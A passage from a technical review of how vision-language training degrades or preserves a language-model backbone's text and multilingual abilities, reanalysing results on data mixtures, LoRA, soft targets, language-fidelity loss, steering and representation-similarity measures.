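Training on images alone lowered the average text score by 3.4 to 3.7 points. Adding about 11,000 text examples, 6% of the mixture, recovered most or all of that loss. Larger shares of text raised the average well above the original backbone's, and the image scores held up even when three-quarters of the examples had no image.

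However, these averages make the training look better than it is. The raw 3B Llama scored 24.1 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, and 44.7 after training on the 6% mixture. It can't have learned that much law and biology from 186,000 examples that were mostly about pictures, so it more likely learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. Gains of this kind offset losses elsewhere, so the average can stay level even when the model loses abilities.

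Two reading tests, CosmosQA and RACE, avoid this problem because the raw models already did well on them. CosmosQA has questions about what a short everyday story implies, and RACE has questions from English exams.

| Share of text examples | 3B, CosmosQA | 3B, RACE | 8B, CosmosQA | 8B, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone not yet updated | 67.8 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| 6% | 47.6 | 58.6 | 59.5 | 71.4 |
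| 25% | 59.4 | 68.0 | 64.4 | 74.2 |
| 75% | 64.8 | 70.3 | 76.7 | 79.9 |

Here, scores fall by 8 to 20 points with LLaVA-1.5's share of text, and only the 75% mixture fully or nearly restores them. This is the clearest evidence so far that text in the mixture protects an ability the backbone already had rather than teaching it a new one.

The total is fixed, though, so every added text example replaces an image example. These runs don't show whether the 75% mixture does better because it has more text or because it has fewer images. Small differences may also be unreliable, since a change unrelated to the text data can evidently shift the result by several points. When Tu and colleagues swapped the captions used to train the connector and then trained on images alone, the 3B model's text average rose by 2.9 points and the 8B model's fell by 4.8.

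### Updating a few layers

Training can also update some of the backbone's layers rather than all or none of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Activating Distributed Visual Region within LLMs for Efficient and Effective Vision-Language Training*, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and Bunny, a similar model built on Llama-3-8B. Both backbones have 32 layers. They froze the original matrices and trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) beside them. They kept the data the same, with 665,000 examples for LLaVA and 695,000 for Bunny, and varied how many layers received adapters and which ones.

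With eight evenly spaced layers, Bunny averaged 61.8 on ten image tasks, 99% of the 62.2 it averaged with all 32. Blocks of eight consecutive layers did worse, and the last eight did worst, although developers often choose the last layers when they adapt a language model to a new subject. Wang and colleagues then tested the evenly spaced versions on text benchmarks, including C-Eval and CMMLU, which are exams in Chinese, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems.

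| Model and layers trained | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B backbone | 66.0 | 57.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Bunny, 8 layers | 63.4 | 31.5 | 49.7 | 48.4 |
| Bunny, all 32 layers | 60.3 | 30.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B backbone | 49.8 | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 8 layers | 50.7 | 31.6 | 39.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, all 32 layers | 50.5 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 37.3 |

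Training only a quarter of Bunny's layers reduced the drop in its scores on the three exams by between half and four-fifths. It made almost no difference on BIG-Bench Hard, where both versions of Bunny lost about 27 points. Wang and colleagues describe their method as minimally compromising language ability, which is hard to reconcile with the BIG-Bench Hard result.

The prompt may be part of the reason. Its instructions were to answer "in a word or phrase", but they allowed an explanation. Llama-3 may have worked through the problems in writing, while Bunny may have learned from image questions to give only the answer and so lost the benefit of written reasoning. Training eight layers could be enough to teach that habit. Comparing reply lengths would test this.

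The text comparison covers only the evenly spaced set and full training, so it shows that changing fewer layers did less damage, but not that the spacing mattered for language. The LLaVA-1.5 results are less informative because the model lost little on these exams even with every layer trained. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was also only slightly higher than Vicuna's (11.44 compared with 11.32).

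### The same recipe on nine backbones

The contrast between Bunny and LLaVA-1.5 suggests that the outcome depends on the backbone. In *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning*, Srivastava, Harun and colleagues (2024) varied only the backbone, putting nine language models through LLaVA-1.5's two training stages with the same data and learning rates. Six of the nine belong to the Pythia family, whose developers trained models of different sizes on the same text so that researchers could compare them.

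The table gives the change, in points, on five tests of text ability. Four are multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, and the fifth is LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage.

| Backbone | Multiple-choice tests | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.9 | −12.0 |
| Pythia 410M | +1.2 | −8.6 |
| Pythia 1B | +1.6 | −5.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | −0.6 | −8.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | −1.7 | −9.2 |
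| Pythia 1.4B, instruction-tuned | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | −2.6 | −4.4 |
| Vicuna 1.5, 7B | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Llama 2, 7B | +2.2 | +0.4 |

Across all five tests, five models lost ability and four gained. The losses are mostly on LAMBADA, where scores don't depend on formatting or reply length. Strict grading of output rules therefore can't explain them, though it may explain much of what Choi and colleagues found on IFEval. A model that has just been trained to answer questions may have become worse at continuing a story.

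Srivastava and colleagues report less forgetting in larger models, as does *PaLM-E*. Their Pythia results support this only up to 1 billion parameters. In larger Pythia models, the drop on LAMBADA grows from 5.0 points to 9.2. The 7B models lost less, but they come from other model families with different training data.

They also conclude that instruction-tuned backbones resist forgetting because their earlier training resembles LLaVA's. The raw scores suggest another explanation. Before training on any images, the instruction-tuned Pythia 1.4B scored 33.8 on LAMBADA and the plain version scored 49.0. Text-only instruction tuning had apparently already lowered its score by about 15 points, more than LLaVA training lowered the score of any of the nine models. After LLaVA training, the plain version was still ahead, 40.9 to 34.8. At 7B, the LAMBADA score of the instruction-tuned model, Vicuna,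 fell, while that of plain Llama 2 rose slightly.

### Methods for limiting the loss

Srivastava and colleagues then tested methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on new tasks without losing performance on old ones. The five methods they list are ordinary training, LoRA, soft targets, mSGM, which combines those last two, and rehearsal, which mixes in some examples from earlier tasks. They compared all but rehearsal on the smallest model, Pythia 160M. The scores below are harmonic means, which stay close to a model's worst result.

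| Training method | Text score | Change | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Pythia) | 32.6 | | 0.0 |
| Ordinary LLaVA training | 24.8 | −7.8 | 5.3 |
| LoRA | 30.9 | −1.7 | 2.4 |
| mSGM | 29.9 | −2.7 | 3.4 |
| Soft targets | 29.8 | −2.8 | 10.6 |

Soft targets did best overall, since they removed most of the text loss and doubled the image score. They work by changing what counts as a perfect prediction. Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for the correct next token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Soft targets lower the first to $1-\alpha$ and share $\alpha$ equally among the other $N-1$ tokens. If $p_j$ is the probability the model gives token $j$, $y_j$ its target and $z_j$ its score before conversion to a probability, then training changes the score in proportion to

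$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = y_j - p_j .$$

With ordinary targets, this push on the correct token shrinks but never reaches zero, because $p_j$ never reaches 1. Training therefore keeps raising that token's score and lowering all the others, even on examples the model already gets right. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the setting that worked best, the push stops at a probability of 0.99 and reverses above it. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that this preserves the scores of unlikely tokens, which the model needs for other kinds of text.

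The gain depends on the setting. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the model lost only 0.7 points on text, but it learned little about images. LoRA's results varied more. Its best configuration lost 1.7 points, but two others lost 9.3 and 11.6, more than training every weight did. The 11.6-point loss came from a version with smaller added matrices, so training fewer parameters doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

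Srivastava and colleagues (2026) state in their abstract that their approach reduces the degradation by up to 15%, but in the comparison above the degradation fell from 7.8 points to 2.8, a reduction of nearly two-thirds. On Pythia 2.8B, soft targets raised LAMBADA scores by 8 points and multiple-choice scores by 2 over ordinary training, with almost the same accuracy on images. The method hasn't had a comparable test on a backbone the size of Vicuna.

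### Training on one kind of example at a time

In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues split LLaVA-1.5's data into four groups and trained on them one after another. The "conversations" group holds 158,000 image dialogues and explanations plus the 40,000 ShareGPT chats. The "short questions" group holds about 230,000 questions about photographs, most of which call for a word or phrase. The other two cover reading text in images and locating objects. Each cell shows the change in the text score from the original backbone after that stage of ordinary training. The first row is for Pythia 410M.

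| First stage | Second stage | Third stage | Fourth stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, −0.6 | Short questions, −12.2 | Reading text, −5.0 | Locating objects, −7.7 |
| Conversations, −3.7 | Reading text, −17.2 | Locating objects, −12.7 | Short questions, −26.6 |
| Short questions, −15.7 | Reading text, −11.2 | Conversations, −6.5 | Locating objects, −18.2 |

In all three orders, the loss was smallest right after training on the conversations. In the last row, the conversations came third and reduced the loss from 11.2 points to 6.5. In the first row, training on reading text in images cut the loss by more than half, though that group contains no text-only examples. Losses of this kind look more like a drift towards whatever the model was last trained on, which further training can partly undo, than like erased knowledge.

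Rehearsal helped little by itself. After the short questions, a model that rehearsed 1% of the earlier examples had still lost 10.9 points. The rehearsed examples could only come from LLaVA's data because Srivastava and colleagues treated the backbone's original training text as unavailable. Rehearsal combined with mSGM kept the loss below 3 points throughout the first order. In the second and third orders, the loss peaked at 4.7 and 9.6 points, compared with 26.6 and 18.2 for ordinary training. These models are very small, and some failed the image tasks almost completely, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in models large enough to be useful.

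### Learning rate and reinforcement learning

Tu and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues both updated their backbones at LLaVA-1.5's learning rate, 0.00002. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 ICML paper, varies the learning rate and the length of training. It compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO for teaching Qwen2.5-VL to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

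Supervised fine-tuning at a high learning rate gave better accuracy on the new task but caused catastrophic forgetting in other domains. Gentler settings caused less forgetting. GRPO caused very little throughout. A likely reason is that GRPO trains on answers the model already produces, so it shifts the probabilities of other outputs less.

These results are only indirect evidence of what happens when a backbone first becomes part of a VLM, because Qwen2.5-VL had already been through that process and labelling photographs is a much narrower task than LLaVA's training mixture. Some of the damage was also outside the language model. In a separate test on Qwen2-VL, the vision encoder from the supervised version stayed worse than the original even after retraining. The finding that carries over is that the same data can do very different amounts of harm depending on how aggressively the model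 is trained.

### Images, missing text or large updates

Images alone do not explain the losses well. More than 90% of LLaVA's examples contain an image, yet four of the nine backbones improved on text. Pythia 410M lost almost nothing when trained on a group made up mostly of image conversations, but lost 12 points when trained on short questions about similar photographs. If text-only instruction tuning caused Pythia's 15-point drop on LAMBADA, then the losses can also occur without images.

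A shortage of text has better support as an explanation. In Tu and colleagues' runs, the text average differed by 9 to 10 points between training on images alone and training on text alone, even with the number of updates and the learning rate held fixed, so the number of updates can't be the only cause. But text-only examples don't just lack a picture. They also tend to have longer and more varied answers than questions about photographs do. The stage-by-stage results suggest that the answers matter a great deal, since image data with fuller answers did much less harm.

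The size of the weight update probably limits how much damage training can do. The update is zero for a frozen backbone, and Bunny lost less when fewer of its layers could change. Within that limit, the direction of the change also matters, because otherwise LoRA with smaller matrices could not have done worse than full training. None of these experiments reports both the text scores and how far the weights moved, so it is not yet known how much of the loss that distance explains.

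To separate the effect of the images from that of the answers, another kind of run would replace each training image with a written description and keep the questions, answers and number of updates the same. If text scores fell as far as they do with images, developers could protect the backbone by rewriting the answers, without changing the images.

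## Non-English abilities and the language of the answer

Nearly all the scores so far come from English tests. Many backbones also read and write other languages, but image data in those languages is scarce, so vision-language training usually uses mostly English data.

Three different failures can lower the same multilingual score, but they need different tests. Suppose a user sends a VLM a photograph of a market and asks in Thai how many people are buying fruit. The model may have become worse at Thai, in which case it would also do worse on Thai questions without a picture. It may count correctly but answer in English. Or it may answer in Thai but get the number wrong, although it counts correctly when asked in English.

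| Problem | Comparison that detects it | Does it imply a changed backbone? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker text-only ability | The VLM and its original backbone, given the same text in that language | Yes, if the VLM really started from that backbone |
| Answering in English when there is an image | One VLM, given the same question with a picture and with a description of it | No, because the weights are the same in both cases |
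| Weaker visual reasoning | One VLM, given the same picture and question in two languages | No, because the original backbone may also have been weaker in that language |

A VLM with a frozen backbone can switch to English or reason badly in Thai about pictures, but its text-only Thai can't get worse. Training the backbone may still cause or worsen the language switching and the poor reasoning about pictures. Showing this requires comparing VLMs whose backbones were trained differently.

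### Text-only ability in Basque and Chinese

Arana, Etxaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, built VLMs for Basque, which has roughly a thousandth as much text on the web as English. They used two backbones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Latxa, a version of it adapted to Basque. In the second training stage, they used about 146,000 questions and answers about images and set the share in Basque to 0%, 20%, 80% or 100%, keeping the examples otherwise the same. They then repeated all eight runs with 29,000 text-only instructions added, 80% of them in Basque.

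Arana and colleagues tested text-only ability with BertaQA, a multiple-choice trivia quiz in Basque that emphasises local culture. The VLMs scored lower than their original backbones. Adding text generally reduced the drop, but it remained considerable, especially in the models built on Latxa. Since the researchers trained the models themselves from known checkpoints, the drop must come from that training. They suggest that 29,000 examples may have been too few to prevent it.

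Tu and colleagues had to remove an image example for every text example they added, so they couldn't separate the effect of more text from the effect of fewer images. This experiment kept all the image examples, so the improvement can't come from having fewer of them. However, the models with added text also trained for about a fifth longer.

The drop on BertaQA was smaller when the image examples were all in English or all in Basque than when they mixed the two languages. With one model per mixture, this difference may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that English image data is especially harmful to Basque.

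BertaQA also does not show whether Basque ability declines more than English ability. The exam scores of Bunny, the Llama-3 model that Wang and colleagues trained, allow such a comparison for Chinese. With all its layers trained, Bunny lost slightly more points in English than in Chinese, but Llama-3's Chinese score had started much closer to the guessing rate of 25%. Bunny lost 14% of the margin above guessing in English and 18% to 19% in Chinese, so its Chinese declined somewhat more relative to where it started.

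### The same question with and without a picture

Language fidelity means answering in the language of the question. Hinck and colleagues coined the term image-induced fidelity loss for the fall in fidelity when a prompt includes an image. They took 7,740 tasks in 14 languages, including Hindi, Hebrew and Thai, from three sets of questions about pictures. They gave each task to a model twice, once with the picture and once with a written description in its place. If $F$ is the share of replies in the right language, the effect of the image is

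$$\Delta F = F_{\text{picture}} - F_{\text{description}}.$$

A program called GlotLID identified the language of each reply. Because it made more mistakes on short texts, Hinck and colleagues also labelled 1,000 replies by hand and used those labels to correct the estimates.

In the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5, the picture lowered fidelity by 5.9 to 13.7 points, depending on the question set. The 13B version lost 10.8 to 19.2 points, so a larger backbone didn't help. LLaVA-Gemma-2B, a small model built on Google's Gemma, lost 42.9 to 52.9 points. BakLLaVA also lost fidelity, but on one of the three question sets the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

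The description may account for part of the difference. If it is in the user's language, it adds several sentences of it to the prompt, which could encourage the model to reply in that language, whereas the picture adds no words. A third version of each prompt, with the description in English, would show how much this matters.

### Fourteen variants of LLaVA

LLaVA-1.5's preference for English could have come from any of three sources. Its backbone, Vicuna, was trained mostly on English text. Its vision encoder, CLIP, was trained on English captions. The image examples used to train the combined model were also almost all in English. Hinck and colleagues changed each of these in turn, training 14 variants with LLaVA-1.5's settings.

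For Chinese, they replaced Vicuna with Yi-6B-Chat, a model trained from scratch on Chinese and English. For German, they used LeoLM-7B-Chat, a version of Llama 2 further trained on 65 billion tokens of German. They also machine-translated all of LLaVA's training data, about 1.2 million examples, into both languages. As an alternative to CLIP, they used DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.

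The table gives the estimated effect of each change, in points. A positive number means more replies in the right language when the prompt includes a picture.

| Change | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone competent in the language, instead of Vicuna | +17 | +7 |
| DINOv2 instead of CLIP | −20 | −11 |
| Translated training data instead of English | −16 | −37 |

Hinck and colleagues conclude that a backbone competent in the target language reduces image-induced fidelity loss. Their equation doesn't quite establish this. It is

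$$\text{Fidelity} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 I + \beta_2 (I \times L) + \beta_3 (I \times V) + \beta_4 (I \times D) + \varepsilon,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the prompt has a picture and 0 otherwise, and $L$, $V$ and $D$ mark a changed language model, vision encoder and data language. Without a picture, every term except $\beta_0$ and the error is zero, so the equation assumes that all variants have the same fidelity on descriptions. This means $\beta_2$ captures how much more often the variants with the new backbone answer pictures in the right language, even if they also do so more often for descriptions.

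For example, suppose a variant with Vicuna answers in Chinese 80% of the time when given descriptions and 60% when given pictures, while one with Yi does so 97% and 77% of the time. Pictures lower both rates by 20 points, but the equation would attribute a 17-point gain to Yi. Yi probably does answer in Chinese more often whatever the prompt contains, so some of the reported gain may be unrelated to images. It is still an improvement for users who send pictures.

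### Errors in translated training data

Surprisingly, models trained on machine-translated German questions and answers about pictures answered in German less often. Hinck and colleagues mention the quality of the translation as a possible explanation.

Much of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data has very short answers, which are hard to translate out of context, and a translation program may leave some in English. The original data almost always pairs English questions with English answers, but the translated data could pair German questions with English answers and so teach the model to answer them in English. Running GlotLID over the translated training data would show how common such pairs are.

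Later work with more careful translation found benefits. Arana and colleagues translated their image instructions with a 70B model adapted to Basque, because sentence-by-sentence translation made long answers incoherent. With at least 20% of the examples in Basque, their models did well on Basque questions about photographs. The grader checked for the expected Basque word, so most English answers would have failed. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that multilingual training improved accuracy in German, Spanish, French and Italian without lowering it in English. Training on image instructions in the user's language is therefore not harmful in itself, so translation errors are a more plausible cause of Hinck and colleagues' result.

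Variants with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without captions, answered in the right language less often than those with CLIP. The switch to English therefore does not require CLIP's training on English captions. Hinck and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 may have worked poorly with these backbones. None of the changes had a clear effect on whether the answers were correct.

### Steering the reply towards a language

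The connector might also be responsible, if it placed image vectors close to English words. Hinck and colleagues had already found that these vectors form a cluster separate from text in any language. They then compared image vectors from a Yi-based variant trained in Chinese and a LeoLM-based variant trained in German. The two sets had very similar geometry, as measured by centred kernel alignment. The connector evidently doesn't tailor the vectors to the training language, so they looked for the cause in the backbone.

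They tested this by changing the backbone's hidden states while it wrote its reply. They took the sentence "Describe this image in detail" and its translation into the target language, ran each through the backbone, and recorded the output of a layer $l$ about one third of the way up. The difference gives a direction for that language:

$$a_{\text{lang}} = \text{LLM}_l(x_{\text{lang}}) - \text{LLM}_l(x_{\text{en}}).$$

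They then added this vector to the output of the same layer for every token the model generated. The method needs one translated sentence per language and no training. The table shows how many points the picture changes fidelity on average, with and without steering. The averages exclude English and give equal weight to each language in each question set, so they differ from the ranges above.

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
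|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | −8.5 | −3.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | −17.5 | −10.3 |
| BakLLaVA | −7.3 | +9.8 |
| LLaVA-Gemma-2B | −68.1 | −51.3 |

For the 7B LLaVA, almost all the improvement comes from the smallest question set, which has 60 questions per language. The average loss on that set shrank from 16.8 points to 2.4, but it barely changed on the other two, from 2.9 to 3.3 and from 4.0 to 3.5. The other three models improved more evenly across the three sets.

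A weakness of this measure is that fidelity can't fall far if it is already low, which partly explains BakLLaVA's small loss. On one set of Arabic questions, giving BakLLaVA pictures instead of descriptions lowered its fidelity by only 1 point, but steering raised it to 60.8 points above its level with descriptions. Fidelity can't exceed 100%, so without steering BakLLaVA must have answered in Arabic less than 40% of the time even with descriptions.

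The success of steering shows that a change inside the backbone can alter the language of the reply. Hinck and colleagues take it as confirmation that the language model is responsible for the loss, but steering towards German could offset a preference for English from any source, including the image vectors. They also suggest that visual concepts may be mapped closer to English in backbones whose internal representations already favour English. This would explain the switch even if vision-language training did not change the backbone.

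### Multilingual text during visual training

Pikabea, Lacunza and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization*, tested more directly whether training the backbone affects the language of the reply. They started with Salamandra-7B-Instruct, a model trained on 35 European languages, and followed the four-stage recipe of LLaVA-OneVision. All the image data was in English. The baseline model was trained only on this data. The other models were also trained on 315,496 text-only examples in 21 languages, spread over the last three stages, the last two, or only the last. Most of this text was also in English.

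They then asked each model to caption about 3,600 photographs in several languages. The table gives the percentage of captions written in the language of the prompt. For the last column, they merged the backbone of the model with text in three stages with the original Salamandra by interpolating between the two sets of weights.

| Language | No added text | Text in last three stages | Text in last two | Text in last one | Three stages, then merged |
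|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.7 | 88.7 | 81.3 | 24.5 | 94.1 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 92.9 | 65.4 | 38.4 | 96.4 |
| French | 12.2 | 85.7 | 74.9 | 29.9 | 95.5 |
| Dutch | 5.6 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 49.2 | 96.1 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 52.9 | 24.8 | 50.9 | 92.4 |

The baseline answered in English almost every time, although its backbone was competent in all five languages. So a multilingual backbone doesn't guarantee replies in the right language after long training on English image data.

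The added text had a very large effect. A text-only example never passes through the vision encoder or the connector, so it can directly update only the backbone. Merging is even more specific to the backbone, because it changed only the backbone's weights, and fidelity rose in every language. Together these results are strong evidence that the language of the reply depends on what training does to the backbone.

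Pikabea and colleagues measured fidelity only on prompts with pictures, so their results don't show how much of the fidelity loss the images cause. The baseline may have learned to answer every German prompt in English, with or without a picture. Its 2.7% would then reflect a general change in behaviour more than an effect of the images.

Another run omitted German from the added text. The model captioned in German only 5.4% of the time, so the French, Spanish and Dutch text barely helped, and each language apparently needs some examples of its own.

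The model doesn't need much added text to keep writing in German. When Pikabea and colleagues cut the added text to a quarter, or fewer than 80,000 examples across all languages, the model still wrote 85.0% of its German captions in German. That is probably too few examples to teach it German from scratch, so they probably kept it using the German it had already learned.

Adding more text didn't consistently improve fidelity. Doubling the original amount lowered German fidelity from 88.7% to 73.3% but raised Russian from 52.9% to 93.3%. Pikabea and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and the Russian score had varied between 91.5% and 52.9% with smaller amounts of text. The baseline's near-total failure is far too large and consistent to be chance, but smaller differences between the recipes may not replicate.

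These scores are also somewhat too high, because GlotLID accepts captions with a few stray English words. Pikabea and colleagues therefore also had a language model reject captions that weren't entirely in one language. For their best two models, this lowered the scores by about 10 points or less in most languages and by around 20 in German and Russian. The stricter scores are probably too low, because the language model sometimes rejected correct captions.

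### What merging cost

Adding text had little effect on the models' performance on images, but merging had a large effect. The first four rows of the table give accuracy on English tests. The last three give chrF++ scores, which measure how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

| Test | No added text | Text in last three stages | Three stages, then merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (diagrams) | 74.0 | 75.4 | 57.2 |
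| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 57.0 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 34.2 | 33.6 | 34.1 |
| MMStar (mixed visual questions) | 47.3 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| German captions | 15.0 | 20.4 | 16.1 |
| Spanish captions | 19.1 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| English captions | 27.5 | 28.2 | 25.5 |

Merging lowered the diagram score by 18 points and made the captions worse in all three languages. When asked for German captions, the merged model wrote 94% of them in German but scored only 1.1 points more than the baseline, which wrote nearly all of them in English. Answering in the right language is evidently not enough to make a caption good. Pikabea and colleagues also tried other ways of weighting the two models, and none avoided the trade-off.

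The timing of the text training also matters. *VFA* (2026) reports that after LLaVA-Next-8B, a finished VLM, was trained further on text alone, its scores rose on two multilingual tests but fell by 39.8 points on MaRVL, which tests visual reasoning in several languages. Mixing text with images during training, as Pikabea and colleagues did, at least keeps training the model on images.

### Visual reasoning and the choice of backbone

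A model can answer in the right language and still understand pictures less well in that language. *TowerVision* (Viveiros, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more multilingual backbone helps, using the same training recipe to build VLMs from Google's Gemma 2 and from Tower+, a multilingual model derived from Gemma 2. The table shows how many points a VLM gained or lost with Tower+ as its backbone instead of Gemma 2.

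| Backbone version | TextVQA (English) | OCRBench (English) | CC-OCR (other languages) | ALM-Bench, English | ALM-Bench, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, pretrained | +1.1 | +0.9 | +1.0 | −1.3 | +1.5 |
| 2B, instruction-tuned | −1.9 | −4.4 | +0.2 | +2.1 | +6.0 |
| 9B, pretrained | +0.8 | −2.1 | +4.9 | +1.4 | +4.8 |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | −0.8 | +2.5 | +6.8 | +4.0 | +3.7 |

TextVQA, OCRBench and CC-OCR involve reading text in pictures, and ALM-Bench has questions about images from different cultures. Tower+ does better than Gemma 2 in the two columns for other languages but worse on five of the twelve English results, although Viveiros and colleagues write that it is consistently better. The comparison shows that some of Tower+'s advantage survived the visual training, but not how much of its text ability did. Viveiros and colleagues made about 20% of the training mixture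 text-only to balance text and image performance.

Adding multilingual training data helped the 2B model more than the 9B model. In languages other than English, it raised the 2B model's ALM-Bench score from 67.1 to 81.1 and the 9B model's from 81.1 to 85.2. English scores also rose, by 7.8 points for the 2B model and 6.4 for the 9B. Much of the added data concerns cultural knowledge, which ALM-Bench tests, so some of the gain probably comes from the data's content rather than its language.

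A similar problem affects their experiment on the number of languages. Training on all their languages instead of ten, with the same amount of data, improved the 2B model by 13.9 points in languages it had never seen during visual training. But its English score rose by 15.8 points even though English was in both sets, which transfer between related languages can't easily explain.

Arana and colleagues, by contrast, found little advantage in starting from Latxa, a backbone that already knew Basque, rather than Llama. Their best Latxa and Llama models averaged 0.62 and 0.61 on the image tests. When native speakers compared the models' written answers to 199 questions in Basque, they judged 54% of the comparisons a tie, preferred Latxa in 23% and preferred Llama in 20%. This is probably because both VLMs had 80% of their image instructions in Basque, as well as added Basque text, which gave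 Llama a chance to catch up. Latxa also lost more of its text-only ability during the same training. A backbone that already knows the language should matter more when the visual training contains little of it.

Basque text could partly make up for missing Basque image data. When the image examples were all in English, adding the 29,000 text-only instructions significantly improved the Llama model's answers to Basque questions about pictures. The instructions may have improved its Basque or just stopped it from answering in English.

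The same ambiguity affects a result for English. When all the image examples were in Basque, both models' scores on English picture questions fell drastically, which Arana and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. But the grader checked for an English word in the reply, so a correct answer in Basque would have been marked wrong. Part of the drop may therefore come from the models switching to Basque, the reverse of the usual switch to English.

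Research in 2026 has found language gaps in more specific skills. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs keep track of which attribute belongs to which object when the input language changes. Performance dropped sharply between languages from different families or with different scripts, and less between closely related ones. Interventions on the models showed that the computation linking objects to attributes moved to later layers and had a weaker effect on the answer. Such gaps can carry over to models built on VLMs. *Beyond English* (2026) found that some robot-control models of this kind did little better with non-English instructions than with none. The original language models may have had similar gaps, so these results don't show that visual training weakened the backbone.

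### Preference for English in newer models

A preference for English persists in recent VLMs. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) gave models a correct caption in another language and an incorrect one in English, and most systematically preferred the English caption. The preference was strongest in Gemma 3 and weakest in Qwen 3, and results were worst in Azerbaijani. Models that only match pictures with captions and never generate text also showed the preference, so a habit of writing in English can't be the whole explanation. The models may also process the other languages less well, or give English text higher scores regardless of the picture.

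It is less certain whether the newest released VLMs still switch to English when they write. Pikabea and colleagues' baseline shows that a modern recipe can cause extreme switching if all of its training data is in English. Commercial developers use more varied data, and some train against the switch directly. For example, the Qwen team penalized replies in the wrong language, which could hide any tendency towards English that Qwen3-VL acquired in its earlier training on images.

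## Comparing representations before and after training

Test scores measure only a model's answers, and later training can hide an earlier change, as reinforcement learning may have done in Qwen3-VL. Researchers can look for hidden changes by running the same text through a VLM and its pretrained backbone and comparing their internal vectors. The result depends heavily on how they measure similarity.

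### Cosine similarity, RSA and CKA

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It works well for comparing two words inside one model, but it can mislead when comparing vectors from two models, because training may change what each coordinate stands for while keeping similar words close together. Two other measures avoid this problem by comparing how the words relate to one another within each model.

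Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts from a list of items, such as words. For each model, researchers fill a table $S$ with the similarity of every pair of items, usually the cosine. RSA is the correlation between the two tables, counting each pair once:

$$\text{RSA}(A,B)=\rho\left(\{S^A_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{S^B_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right)$$

With Spearman's rank correlation as $\rho$, RSA is 1 whenever both models put the pairs in the same order, from least to most similar.

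Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) works on the vectors themselves. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' vectors, with one row per item and one column per coordinate, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when the same items stand out in both models, even if they do so along different coordinates.

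### A rotated model

Suppose a toy model has hidden states with two coordinates and an output matrix with four rows: "animal" (1, 0), "tool" (0, 1), "number" (−1, 0) and "colour" (0, −1). Training then rotates every hidden state by 90 degrees but leaves the output matrix unchanged.

| Word | Hidden state before | Top answer before | Hidden state after | Top answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | animal | (−1, 3) | tool |
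| saw | (−1, 2) | tool | (−2, −1) | number |
| red | (−2, −3) | colour | (3, −2) | animal |

The cosine between each word's old and new vectors is 0, which suggests that nothing survived. But the cosines between words are the same before and after: −0.14 for cat and saw, −0.79 for cat and red, and −0.50 for saw and red. RSA is therefore 1. The columns already have a mean of zero, so the matrices for CKA are

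$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}14&7\\7&14\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}14&-7\\-7&14\end{pmatrix},\quad X^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}-7&14\\-14&7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries of each matrix add up to 490, so CKA is $490/(\sqrt{490}\cdot\sqrt{490})=1$.

Both measures give a perfect score even though the model now gets every word wrong. They would give the same score if the output matrix had rotated along with the representations, and the model would then get every word right. Distinguishing the two cases requires checking the model's answers as well as the scores.

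CKA can also miss the loss of a small but important distinction. Suppose the first coordinate is 10 for two words and −10 for two others, and the second coordinate, 1 or −1, separates the words within each pair. If training sets the second coordinate to 0, the model can no longer tell the words in a pair apart, but CKA barely moves:

$$\frac{400^2}{\sqrt{400^2+4^2}\cdot 400}\approx 0.99995$$

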